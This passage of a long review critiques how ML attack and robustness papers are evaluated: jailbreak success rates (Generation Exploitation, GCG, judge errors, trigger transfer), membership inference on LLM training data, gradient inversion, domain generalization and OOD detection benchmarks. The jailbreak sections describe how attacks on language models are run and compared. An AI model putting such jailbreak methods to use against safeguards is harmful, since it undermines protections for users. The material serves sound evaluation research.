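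Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while GCG got only one reply. With 392 independent tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once on 98% of requests. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but these figures are not evidence that it is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries too, using candidates it already produces during its search.

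Their second condition is that each ASR is a valid measurement. Judge errors can break this condition even when both sides use the same judge. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. For one attempt per request:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose two models both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's replies correctly. On the first model, it recognizes 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives a measured ASR of 46%. On the second, it recognizes 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, which gives 60%. The second model looks 14 points less safe only because of the judge's errors. The judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this, so Chouldechova and colleagues want papers to report its errors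 separately for each model and each attack.

In one reported case, researchers noticed that two judges often mistook a harmless type of response from Claude 2.1 for compliance. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models.

The requests can also be invalid, because they may not clearly break the policy they are meant to test. In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, some models complied with 80% to 94% of the unaltered requests in certain categories. These included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were fine. Chu and colleagues had cited a success rate of over 80% in this category as a failure to enforce that policy.

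Chouldechova and colleagues object to papers that use percentages to rank attacks or models, but not to papers meant only to show that a failure is possible.

### Older attacks with fewer resources

Attacks on image classifiers avoid the judge problem, but comparisons between them can still be unfair. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), the survey that contributed 172 attack papers to Zhang's count, reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. It found that papers often compare a new attack with older ones that assume the attacker knows less.

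For example, the ODS-RGF paper reported that its attack needed far fewer queries than an older method, Square Attack. But only ODS-RGF had access to four other image classifiers on the attacker's own computer. When Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four classifiers, the result changed completely.

| Attack | Extra classifiers used | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
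| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack, extended | Yes | 100% | 117 |

The extension was a simple combination of known techniques, and the idea behind it predated ODS-RGF. Even if all the original paper's measurements were correct, its claim to be the state of the art would still be wrong.

Researchers often try to compare attacks fairly by giving each the same number of steps. Suya and colleagues object that a step can take much longer in one attack than in another. SMI-FGSM slightly outperformed MIDI-FGSM when both had the same number of steps, but MIDI-FGSM did better when both had the same running time, because it was nearly twice as fast.

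The usual limit of 40 steps also understated what some attacks could do. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it was given more steps. Most of the errors above overstate an attack's success, but understating an older attack can also make a new one look better by comparison.

Easy tests also hide differences between attacks. Almost every attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time against a standard classifier when the limit on changes to the image is generous. When Suya and colleagues halved that limit, some success rates fell below 60%, and the attacks' ranking could change.

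### A claim about transfer between models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that jailbreaks found by GCG on one set of models also worked on others, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many researchers came to believe that such jailbreaks transfer easily. If they do, an attacker could develop one cheaply on a free model and use it on almost any other model.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested this on 13 open models. They ran GCG three times on each of three combinations of models from the original study, then tried the resulting triggers on all 13. Because some models comply with forbidden requests even without a trigger, Meade and colleagues reported how much each trigger raised the attack success rate above that of the unaltered request.

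The jailbreaks transferred to a few models and failed on others. On the six models that developers had trained for safety using preferences between alternative answers, the average increase in attack success rate was close to zero. Jailbreaks found on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 didn't work even on the 13-billion version. Two other attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN, transferred just as inconsistently.

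Meade and colleagues also reran part of the original experiment, using its keyword matching and taking the best of three runs for each model. They got similar success rates for four models from the 2023 study. They conclude that they reached a different verdict on transfer because they tested a wider range of models. The original figures were reproducible, but the general belief that grew out of them was an overclaim.

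In their new study, Meade and colleagues used only 25 requests, so a small increase on one model could easily be noise, though noise can't explain why all six preference-trained models stayed near zero. They also draw no firm conclusions about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because OpenAI may have blocked these jailbreaks after 2023 without saying so. It is therefore still unclear whether GCG's jailbreaks transferred to those two models as well as Zou and colleagues reported.

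## Attacks on training data: results produced by flawed or favorable tests

In 2023 and 2024, researchers published more than ten membership inference attacks, which are meant to tell whether a language model's training data included a given text. Many tests of these attacks compared older texts with newer ones, and a program that only counted words could often separate the two groups better than the attacks. On cleaner tests, most of the attacks do little better than guessing. Later work found, however, that membership inference attacks do work on certain kinds of data or with a great deal of computing.

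### How the attack and its score work

A membership inference attack gives each text a score and guesses "in the training data" if the score passes some threshold. The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which is low when the model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words):

loss = −(1/n) Σₜ log P(token t | all earlier tokens)

Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss on a text is some evidence that the model was trained on it. But some texts are easy to predict even if they were not in the training data, so other attacks try to correct for this. Zlib divides the loss by the size of the text after compression. Min-K% uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability.

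Researchers need both members (texts from the training data) and non-members to test an attack. The usual measure is again the AUC, which here is the chance that the attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Some papers also report the share of members an attack catches while wrongly flagging only 1% or 5% of non-members.

The AUC measures leakage from the model only if both groups come from the same source. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, imagine someone adding "The quick, brown fox jumps" to the start of every training text and no others. An attack that looks for this phrase would be almost perfect without using the model.

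### Old texts against new ones

Splitting a dataset at random gives two groups from the same source. Researchers can rarely do this for large language models because the training data are usually secret and, as Rando and colleagues point out, retraining one without a particular text is impractical.

In 2023, two research groups instead used dates to separate members from non-members. Weijia Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA, a dataset with Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onward as non-members. A model trained between those dates can't have been trained on the newer pages. A group led by Matthieu Meeus did something similar with books and academic papers.

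Here is an invented example with eight texts:

| Text | In the training data? | Latest year mentioned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 2009 | 2.1 |
| B | Yes | 2014 | 2.6 |
| C | Yes | 2016 | 2.9 |
| D | Yes | None | 3.4 |
| E | No | None | 2.4 |
| F | No | 2023 | 3.0 |
| G | No | 2023 | 3.2 |
| H | No | 2024 | 3.6 |

There are 16 ways to pair a member with a non-member. The member has the lower loss in 11 of them, so the loss attack has an AUC of 11/16, or 0.69.

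A rule that guesses "member" unless the text mentions 2023 or later gets 12 pairs right and ties on the four that include E. Ties count as half, so its AUC is 14/16, or 0.88, which is higher than the attack's even though the rule doesn't use the model.

The attack's 0.69 may also have nothing to do with training. Text about unfamiliar events is harder for a model to predict, so the model's loss would tend to be higher on the 2023 texts even if it had never been trained on A to D. If we replaced F, G and H with texts from the same period as A to D that the developers happened to leave out, the rule would drop to 0.5, and we would have to rerun the attack to find out how much of its 0.69 remained.

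### Word counts that beat the attacks

The real datasets have the same problem. On WikiMIA, the best published attack caught 43.2% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, caught 52.3% with a rule that checks whether the latest date in the text is before 2023, and 94.7% with a simple classifier based on word counts. Neither method queries the model. On all eight datasets they studied, a "blind" method of this kind beat the best reported attack.

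Some of those wins were small, such as an AUC of 79.9% against 79.6%. The word-count classifiers also learned from labeled members and non-members, which many attacks don't have. This would make a comparison between attacks unfair, but a blind method only needs an AUC above 50% to show that members and non-members differ.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reported much the same finding in their survey *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, which appeared the same week.

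| Dataset | AUC of the original attack | AUC from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| BookMIA (excerpts from books) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Project Gutenberg (old books) | 0.86 | At least 0.97 |
| arXiv papers | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The last two datasets came from Meeus's own group, which had tried to avoid the problem by choosing books first published in the same period, 1850 to 1910. But Project Gutenberg, an online library, had added the non-members to its collection later, and by then it had changed the standard text it puts in each file. For example, Das and colleagues found that links ending in .htm now ended in .html. When Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, word counts still gave an AUC of 0.89.

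Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. When Meeus and colleagues compared papers from February and March 2023, a classifier based on word counts had an AUC of only 0.53. But Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term from a computer vision conference.

### The same attacks with a proper split

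Duan, Suri and colleagues (*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024) tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's training data, a public collection called the Pile, comes with a held-out test set from the same sources. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any type of text except code from GitHub.

Duan and colleagues then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles from August 2023 or later. With the same model and attack, the best AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.579 to 0.796. This is strong evidence that dates alone can produce the high scores in earlier papers. But they couldn't recreate those papers' exact experiments, so they don't claim that dates explain the whole difference.

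Maini and Suri (2025), in *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper*, tested an attack from a paper that had won an award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. They ran it on older and newer texts, none of which the models had trained on, so the AUC should have been 0.5. It was between 0.64 and 0.69, because the attack was detecting a difference between the two groups that had nothing to do with membership in the training data. When members and non-members came from the same source, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.60, while the original paper had reported 0.7 and higher.

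Meeus and colleagues also tested five recent attacks on a proper split. The papers that proposed these attacks had reported improvements over older methods, but none of the attacks did significantly better than guessing in this test.

Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low scores. The first is that language models train on enormous amounts of text and see most of it about once, so a single text leaves little trace. The second is that members and non-members overlap. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia texts also appear in the training data. Rando and colleagues give the example of a model that hasn't trained on Harry Potter but knows the plot from reviews and fan discussions.

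Removing overlapping texts can bring back the original flaw. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with little overlap, the best AUC on GitHub code rose from 0.69 to 0.91. But the remaining non-members were unusual enough that Meeus and colleagues could identify them from word counts alone, with an AUC of 0.86.

### Where membership inference does work

The attacks above take little compute. A stronger attack, called LiRA, trains many "reference models", some with a given text and some without it. The attacker then checks which group the target model's loss on that text more closely resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested LiRA by training over 4,000 reference models. It assigned texts to models at random, so the attack couldn't use dates to tell which texts a model was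 trained on.

LiRA clearly beat guessing, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.70 on models that saw each text once and had a standard amount of training data for their size. Repeating texts during training made the attack stronger. For one small model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the whole dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, with the same total amount of training.

This shows that a model can leak membership even when attacks that need little compute fail. It is less clear that anyone could exploit the leak in practice, since Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models per attack and had full control over the training data. Their attack on the largest model, which had about a billion parameters, reached an AUC of only 0.55, and the results for smaller models showed no steady trend that could be extended to today's much larger ones. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference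 Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* also reports that, at very strict thresholds, the items LiRA flags change considerably from one run to the next. Accusing a developer on the basis of a single run would therefore be risky.

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested the attacks that need little compute under cleaner conditions. In one, Wang and colleagues used copies of Pythia models saved partway through training. Texts the model had already processed were members, and texts that came later in the same shuffled order were non-members. None of the six attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5, which is chance level. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the test could have missed a small effect, such as a true AUC of 0.52.

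*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found more cause for concern in OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data. It matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. Word counts then separated the two groups no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.50. The best of the 18 attacks tested averaged 0.68. Zlib, which dates from around 2021, matched or beat every later method.

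That average combines very different results for different types of data. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems that developers also use as a benchmark, Zlib reached 0.99 against the largest model. On ordinary web pages, the better attacks averaged 0.62. Repetition in the training data doesn't explain the gap, because the web pages appeared more often than the math problems. An auditor may therefore be able to tell whether a developer trained on a math benchmark, but the attacks are little help in finding one person's medical record in a web crawl.

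Shi and colleagues also made a version of their benchmark without the matching. On one set of web pages about math, removing the matching raised the AUC of the plain loss attack by 0.29 and lowered that of Zlib by 0.31. A mismatch between the groups can therefore make an attack look weaker or stronger than it is, so readers can't correct the old papers by subtracting a fixed amount.

Even in a clean comparison, the result depends on which measure the researchers report. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) found that a ranking of attacks reversed when it switched from measuring how well they identify training-set members with few false alarms to measuring AUC. It notes that many recent papers report only AUC in their main text.

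A low AUC does not mean that training data are safe. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could tell that a text was in the training data and how easily they could get the model to reproduce it. According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) is also riskier than the original training because it makes models memorize more.

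### Rebuilding data from a batch of one

Gradient inversion is the attack on federated learning that tries to reconstruct private data from the updates that devices send. A typical update is a gradient, which describes how the model should change to fit a device's data better. The gradient is an average over a batch of B examples:

g = (1/B) Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ)

An attacker who sees the gradient g starts with made-up examples and adjusts them until their gradient matches g. If the attack works, the made-up examples end up looking like the private ones.

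With a batch of one, the gradient g is computed from a single example, so an attacker reconstructing a 32 by 32 color image has to recover 3,072 values. With a batch of 100, the attacker has to recover 307,200 values from a gradient of the same size that mixes all the images together.

Researchers noticed early on that the published attacks depended on favorable conditions. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) reports that the attacks had worked only on batches of up to 100, and that a leading one made two strong, unstated assumptions. Zhang's remark that such attacks often work best on a single example comes from a more recent survey by Carletti and colleagues. Du and colleagues, whom Zhang also cites, found in their survey that simple measures such as rounding the gradient or sending only part of it can stop some attacks, but that engineers must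 tune these measures carefully to avoid making the model much worse.

A recognizable photograph rebuilt from a gradient is evidence of a leak, and unlike a membership inference score, it doesn't depend on a comparison group. The result is valid for a batch of one, but concluding from it that federated learning in general exposes its users' data is an overclaim, since real devices may use larger batches. That conclusion may become easier to defend, because researchers have since extended the attacks to large batches and to language models, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

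### How one flaw got into so many papers

Researchers quickly caught the flaw in membership inference tests that split texts by date. The first two papers to use such a split appeared in October 2023, and Duan and colleagues warned about it in February 2024. Yet Meeus and colleagues list at least ten later attacks that relied on data split this way, the most recent from September 2024. Some of the researchers behind these attacks had probably finished their experiments before the warning, but others had months to respond.

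The datasets were free, and using them looked like good practice because the obvious way to compare a new attack with earlier ones is to test it on the same data. Each new paper that used WikiMIA made it look more like the standard test and gave the next author another result to beat. The flaw also spread beyond attack papers, because researchers used the same datasets to judge whether watermarks protect privacy or whether a model had really unlearned something.

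Using AUC probably made the problem harder to notice. Researchers know that guessing gives 0.5, so 0.74 looks like evidence of memorization. On WikiMIA, the relevant comparison was the 0.99 that word counts achieve, but the early papers didn't report it.

Testing on a proper split didn't always reveal the problem. In the overview by Meeus and colleagues, five of the new attacks from 2024 had also been tested on MIMIR, which Duan's group built from the Pile's own split. But MIMIR comes in several versions, and the strictest removes so many overlapping texts that word counts can again separate texts in the training data from those outside it. An author could easily have taken a good score on that version as confirmation that the attack worked.

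Maini and Suri partly blame incentives and argue that giving awards to papers with known flaws discourages careful testing. Any of these researchers could easily have run the blind test, which needs only a standard word-count classifier and no access to the language model. But a researcher who ran it on WikiMIA would have lost the paper's main result, and apparently no reviewer insisted on the test.

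## Out-of-distribution benchmarks and gains that disappear under equal conditions

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty training methods meant to help models cope with data unlike their training data. In a large comparison that year, eight such methods were given the same networks and tuning as plain training, and none beat it by more than one percentage point on average. Some later methods do beat it, but by amounts that vary a lot between datasets. Tests of out-of-distribution detection had a more basic flaw, because many of the supposedly unfamiliar images showed things the model had been trained to recognize.

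### How researchers build an OOD benchmark

A benchmark starts with data from several domains, meaning sources or conditions that differ, such as hospitals, cities or drawing styles. Researchers train a model on all domains but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for each domain. With d domains:

score = (1/d) Σₖ (accuracy on domain k after training on the other d − 1 domains)

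PACS, a popular example, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) ran this test for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, plain training averaged 85.7%, with 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons.

Such a benchmark can be made from any existing dataset with a column for place, date, style or class. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) created over 700 OOD tests from three existing databases by applying six rules, such as leaving out every material that contains a given chemical element.

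The author also chooses the distribution shift, the baseline, and the tuning data, and each choice can change the result.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed, DomainBed, to compare methods with these choices held fixed. It had seven image datasets and nine training methods. One was plain training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the training domains and minimizes the average error. Most of the others use the division into domains, for instance by training the network to produce similar internal features in every domain. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

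Plain training averaged 67.0%. The best method, CORAL, averaged 67.2% and the worst, DRO, 65.5%. Plain training also beat the best results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in earlier papers:

| Dataset | Best earlier result | Plain training in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

The table is not a fair comparison, because DomainBed used a larger network than most earlier papers and altered the training images more heavily. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say their result doesn't refute earlier work, since the older methods might improve with the same techniques. But the result does show that a weak baseline could have produced gains as large as those papers reported.

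The average also hides differences between datasets. A method called Mixup beat plain training by 1.5 points on Office-Home but lost to it by 1.6 on DomainNet. An author who tested on only one of the two could have concluded that Mixup helps or that it hurts, depending on which dataset they chose.

### What tuning on the test domain adds

Tuning is awkward in this field because researchers aren't supposed to have data from the test domain. They can choose settings using data held back from the training domains, or leave out one training domain at a time and see which settings work on it. They can also break the rule and pick the settings that work best on the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried all three methods, although they don't consider the last a valid way to run a benchmark.

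The choice mattered most on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which color correlates with the label and the correlation changes between domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method designed to ignore such correlations.

| Data for tuning | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Part of each training domain | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One training domain at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

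A paper would report a gain of 18.2 points for IRM (70.2 against 52.0) if it tuned IRM on the test domain but took its baseline from a paper that didn't. When both methods are tuned on a held-out part of the training domains, IRM is 0.2 points behind. When both are tuned on the test domain, IRM is 11.7 points ahead, so good settings for IRM exist, but neither legitimate tuning method selected them.

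Equal access to the test domain can still favor one method. Suppose two methods have the same average accuracy across 20 settings, but the standard deviation is 1 point for the first and 3 points for the second. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of the 20 is about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Picking the best setting for each method therefore adds 1.9 points to the first and 5.6 to the second, which looks 3.7 points better only because it is more sensitive to its settings.

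With test-domain tuning, IRM had a slightly higher average than plain training over all seven datasets (69.2% against 68.9%). This lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, plain training averaged about 71% and IRM about 69%.

Authors can also learn about the test domain in less direct ways. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists looking at images from the test domain before choosing settings, training on unlabeled images from it, and choosing settings that raise a public benchmark score. The last is hard to avoid, since anyone who builds on the best-scoring published method is using information from the test domain. One remedy in the textbook is to publish only a ranking of methods, though a ranking also reveals some information about the domain.

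Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that pretraining is another source of leaks. The usual networks have already trained on labeled ImageNet photographs, which may help explain the 97.8% accuracy on photographs in PACS. They recommend training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and testing on several domains.

VQA-CP, a popular benchmark of questions about pictures, re-splits an older dataset so that the usual answer to a given type of question differs between training and testing. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reports that the benchmark had no official validation set, so researchers tuned almost every method on the test set. They had also designed almost all of these methods specifically for that test set.

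Test-domain tuning is still in use. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) openly reports using it for DomainBed results and applies the same rule to every method. This is much better than an undisclosed difference in tuning between methods, but a user with no data from the new domain can't expect the same accuracy.

### Comparisons since 2020

Plain training no longer matches the best methods when it starts from a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five DomainBed datasets. Plain training averaged 65.5%, while CLIPood, which keeps the model close to its pretrained state, averaged 78.1%.

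But the pretrained model scored 71.5% before further training. Plain training lowered its score, so nearly half of CLIPood's 12.6-point lead comes from avoiding that drop. Teterwak and colleagues also used the settings each method's developers recommended, so some methods may have been tuned more than others.

They then split the test images by how well the pretrained model had matched each one with its correct label. CLIPood scored 84.7% on the well-matched images and 57.1% on the others. Some of that drop is due to harder images, because even a model trained on the test domain fell from 91.0% to 75.8%. But the gap between CLIPood and that model grew from 6 points to 19. The newer methods seem to preserve what the model learned in pretraining more than they improve its handling of unfamiliar images.

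The baseline, plain training, also keeps improving. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes another study by Teterwak's group that made it substantially stronger through better initialization and training procedures. A method that beats plain training as it was done in 2020 may not beat a well-run version today.

In 2026, Dong, Li and colleagues published *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, a similar comparison for models that combine signals such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks, and they say in the abstract that specialized methods offer "only marginal improvements" over plain training. Their tables don't fully support this. The best method beat plain training by one point at judging sentiment (66.6% against 65.6%), but by eight at diagnosing motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%).

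Their finding that no method wins everywhere is better supported. MBCD, one of the nine methods tested, beat plain training by five points on kitchen videos with sound but came last on the motor data.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar images

A benchmark for OOD detection combines familiar images, usually from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, with images that should belong to none of those classes. The detector scores every image, and researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar images. They then report the false acceptance rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images the detector also accepts.

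In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the common "unfamiliar" sets. Ignoring unclear cases, they found objects from ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the images from Places and 57.0% of those from Species, but in only 2.5% of a set of plant photographs. Some of the overlap was clear from the labels. For example, Places includes hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. In other cases, it was clear only from the picture, such as a plate next to a table knife.

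If c is the share of contaminated images and a is the share of those that the detector accepts:

measured rate = (1 − c) × true false acceptance rate + c × a

A detector that never accepts a truly unfamiliar image and recognizes 95% of the familiar objects would have a measured acceptance rate on Places of 0.595 × 0.95, or about 57%. A worse detector that accepts 10% of the truly unfamiliar images and recognizes only half of the familiar objects would look better, with a rate of about 34%.

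Bitterwolf and colleagues give real examples of this. A strong classifier recognized the oranges behind a flying fox, and the benchmark counted that as an error. A weaker classifier mistook the flying fox for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the benchmark counted the result as a correct rejection.

NINCO, a replacement dataset, contains 5,879 individually checked images. On these images, many detectors still didn't consistently outperform the simplest one, which uses only the classifier's confidence in its top label.

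In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of contamination with a current classifier, picking the best of 21 detectors for each test set. The false acceptance rate averaged 22.6% over eleven older sets and was 12.2% on a combined sample of cleaned images from the same sets. More of the cleaned images come from the easier sets, which by a rough calculation explains two or three of the about 10 percentage points between the two rates. Contamination probably accounts for most of the rest.

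The familiar images contain errors too. Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 images in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled "electric ray". The best detector accepted 65.0% of them as familiar, compared with 16.9% of NINCO and 1.2% of the plant photographs. These images are unusually hard, since the people who labeled ImageNet got them wrong. An author could report almost any error rate between 1% and 65% for this classifier by choosing which unfamiliar images to test.

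### Comparing detectors

*OpenOOD* (2022) is a counterpart to DomainBed for out-of-distribution detection. It implemented over 30 methods in one codebase because earlier comparisons were often unfair and inconclusive. Unlike Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper, it concluded that the field had made significant progress. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extended the comparison to 40 methods and to ImageNet-1K.

However, comparing methods using common code doesn't produce a single winner. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) compared methods on 140 unfamiliar datasets and found that none was best on all of them. Its new method was consistently near the top, which is a more modest claim than most papers make and more useful to someone who can't predict what data a model will encounter.

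Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better benchmarks can't solve the problem. Most detectors use a classifier trained only to tell its own classes apart. A classifier for cars and trucks isn't trained to distinguish a truck from a dog, so it may confidently label a dog "truck". Some detectors check whether the classifier's prediction is uncertain, and others check whether its internal features are unusual. Neither directly tests whether the image comes from a different distribution.

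In one experiment, a small network was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. A detector based on the network's features separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence can also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several familiar objects, which makes the classifier unsure which label to choose, and detectors separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6.

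Li and colleagues also tested popular remedies:

- Training the classifier to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection on most of their benchmarks, but cut its accuracy on familiar objects in altered images by over 10%.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the outliers in training resembled those in the test.
- Measuring how unsure the model is about its own parameters became less useful with more training data, because that uncertainty shrinks.
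- Larger models helped slowly. Even the largest left an error of over 5% on a hard test that, by their estimate, no detector using its features could remove.

As part of their evidence, Li and colleagues report that confidence-based detectors did no better than chance on images of striped things from the Textures dataset. But Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that this category often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so a confident classifier may be right about those images.

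The argument establishes that no detector is guaranteed to catch every kind of unfamiliar input, but a detector may still catch enough of them for some uses. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested six methods on photographs of plant diseases, and the best improved detection over the simple confidence score without making the classifier less accurate on familiar diseases.

### What counts as outside

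Out-of-distribution tests depend on knowing what the model trained on. Researchers roughly knew this when models trained only on ImageNet, which contains few drawings, so a sketch was plausibly new to those models. Later models such as CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, did far better on sketches, and many researchers concluded that these models generalize well.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) compared two CLIP models, one trained on 57 million photographs and the other on an equally large random sample of a web collection of 200 million images. The collection, which had been used to train CLIP models, contained at least 16 million drawings, paintings and similar images. The two models were about equally accurate on photographs, but on cleaned test sets of drawings and similar images, the random-sample model scored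 39.6% and the photographs-only model 17.8%. More than half of the apparent ability to generalize to such images therefore came from having trained on them.

In an earlier study, Mayilvahanan's group removed near-copies of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well. The new study shows that this check was too weak because it left around 11 million other drawings and paintings in the training data.

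Detection has the same difficulty. *ICONIC-444* (2026) warns that pretraining data may include images similar to those meant to be unfamiliar, which makes detectors look better than they are. For models trained on images and text from the web, *OODBench* (2026) argues that nobody can verify that a class is new, and that benchmarks based on new classes are therefore ill-posed.

*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) proposes defining "out of distribution" separately for each stage of training. An input might be common in the web data but unlike anything in the later fine-tuning data. Separate definitions are clearer than a single label, but they don't help outsiders when the developer keeps a stage's data secret. Membership inference researchers split texts by date because they faced the same obstacle.

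Even when the training data are fully public, a supposedly new test can closely resemble them. In the materials study, Li, Rubungo and colleagues removed one chemical element at a time from the training data and tested how well models predicted the energy of compounds containing it. The strongest model explained over 95% of the variation in 85% of these tests, and a much simpler model did so in 68%. Most left-out elements resemble others that stay in the training data, so the models could interpolate.

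To test this, the researchers mapped the materials by how the model represents them and checked whether the test items lay in regions with plenty of training data. Other researchers had presented good predictions for materials with five or more elements, after training only on simpler ones, as a sign of emergent ability in large models. However, 92% of those materials lay in well-covered regions. Leaving oxygen compounds out of training was a much harder test, with 87% of the test items outside such regions, and the model explained almost none of the variation among them. Its predictions could still help to rank materials, because the errors were largely systematic. In one database, the model overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

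More training data also affects the two kinds of shift differently. For materials with five or more elements, a larger training set steadily reduced the error. When the researchers left out hydrogen, increasing the training set from about 10,000 to a million examples made the error five times as large. Researchers who test only the easy kind of shift could therefore wrongly conclude that more data solves the problem.

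The 92% and 87% figures depend on a two-dimensional map and a cutoff that the researchers chose, and the map only roughly predicts errors. But the large differences in accuracy between the tests hold regardless of the map.

### Shifts that matter outside the benchmark

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned their own datasets, pointing out that someone who needs a model to classify cartoons would just label some cartoons. They suggested studying shifts between hospitals or cities instead. Later that year, Koh and colleagues released WILDS with shifts of this kind, including the tumor slides on which accuracy fell by about 23 points at a new hospital.

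Terra Incognita, one of the DomainBed datasets, tests models on wildlife camera photos from locations they didn't train on. The best method that Teterwak and colleagues tested scored 58.5%, while a model that had also trained on photos from the test locations scored 92.4%. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because these cameras often take several frames of the same animal, and a random split can put some in the training set and others in the test set. Even so, the 34-point gap is far larger than the differences between methods that most of these papers report.

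The gap is even larger for the motors in the comparison by Dong and colleagues. Under one set of operating conditions, the best method diagnosed 51.1% of cases correctly, compared with 99.8% for a model trained on data from those conditions. A factory can't always close that gap by collecting more data, since it might have to wait for motors to fail in every way under every condition.

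## Papers reporting that new language models fail on altered problems

Researchers can test a language model out of distribution without collecting new data. They change the names, numbers, wording or length of problems the model already solves, and report how far its score falls. Many papers that do this conclude that the model memorizes solutions and doesn't reason. In the two best-known cases, both from a research group at Apple, critics found that part of the drop came from flaws in the tests. But other researchers who repeated the tests found some of the same weaknesses.

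### What a drop can show

Altered problems fill the grid of possible papers quickly, because researchers can run the same set on every new model. A drop shows that the model's score on the original problems overstates how well it does on the altered ones. There are at least three possible reasons:

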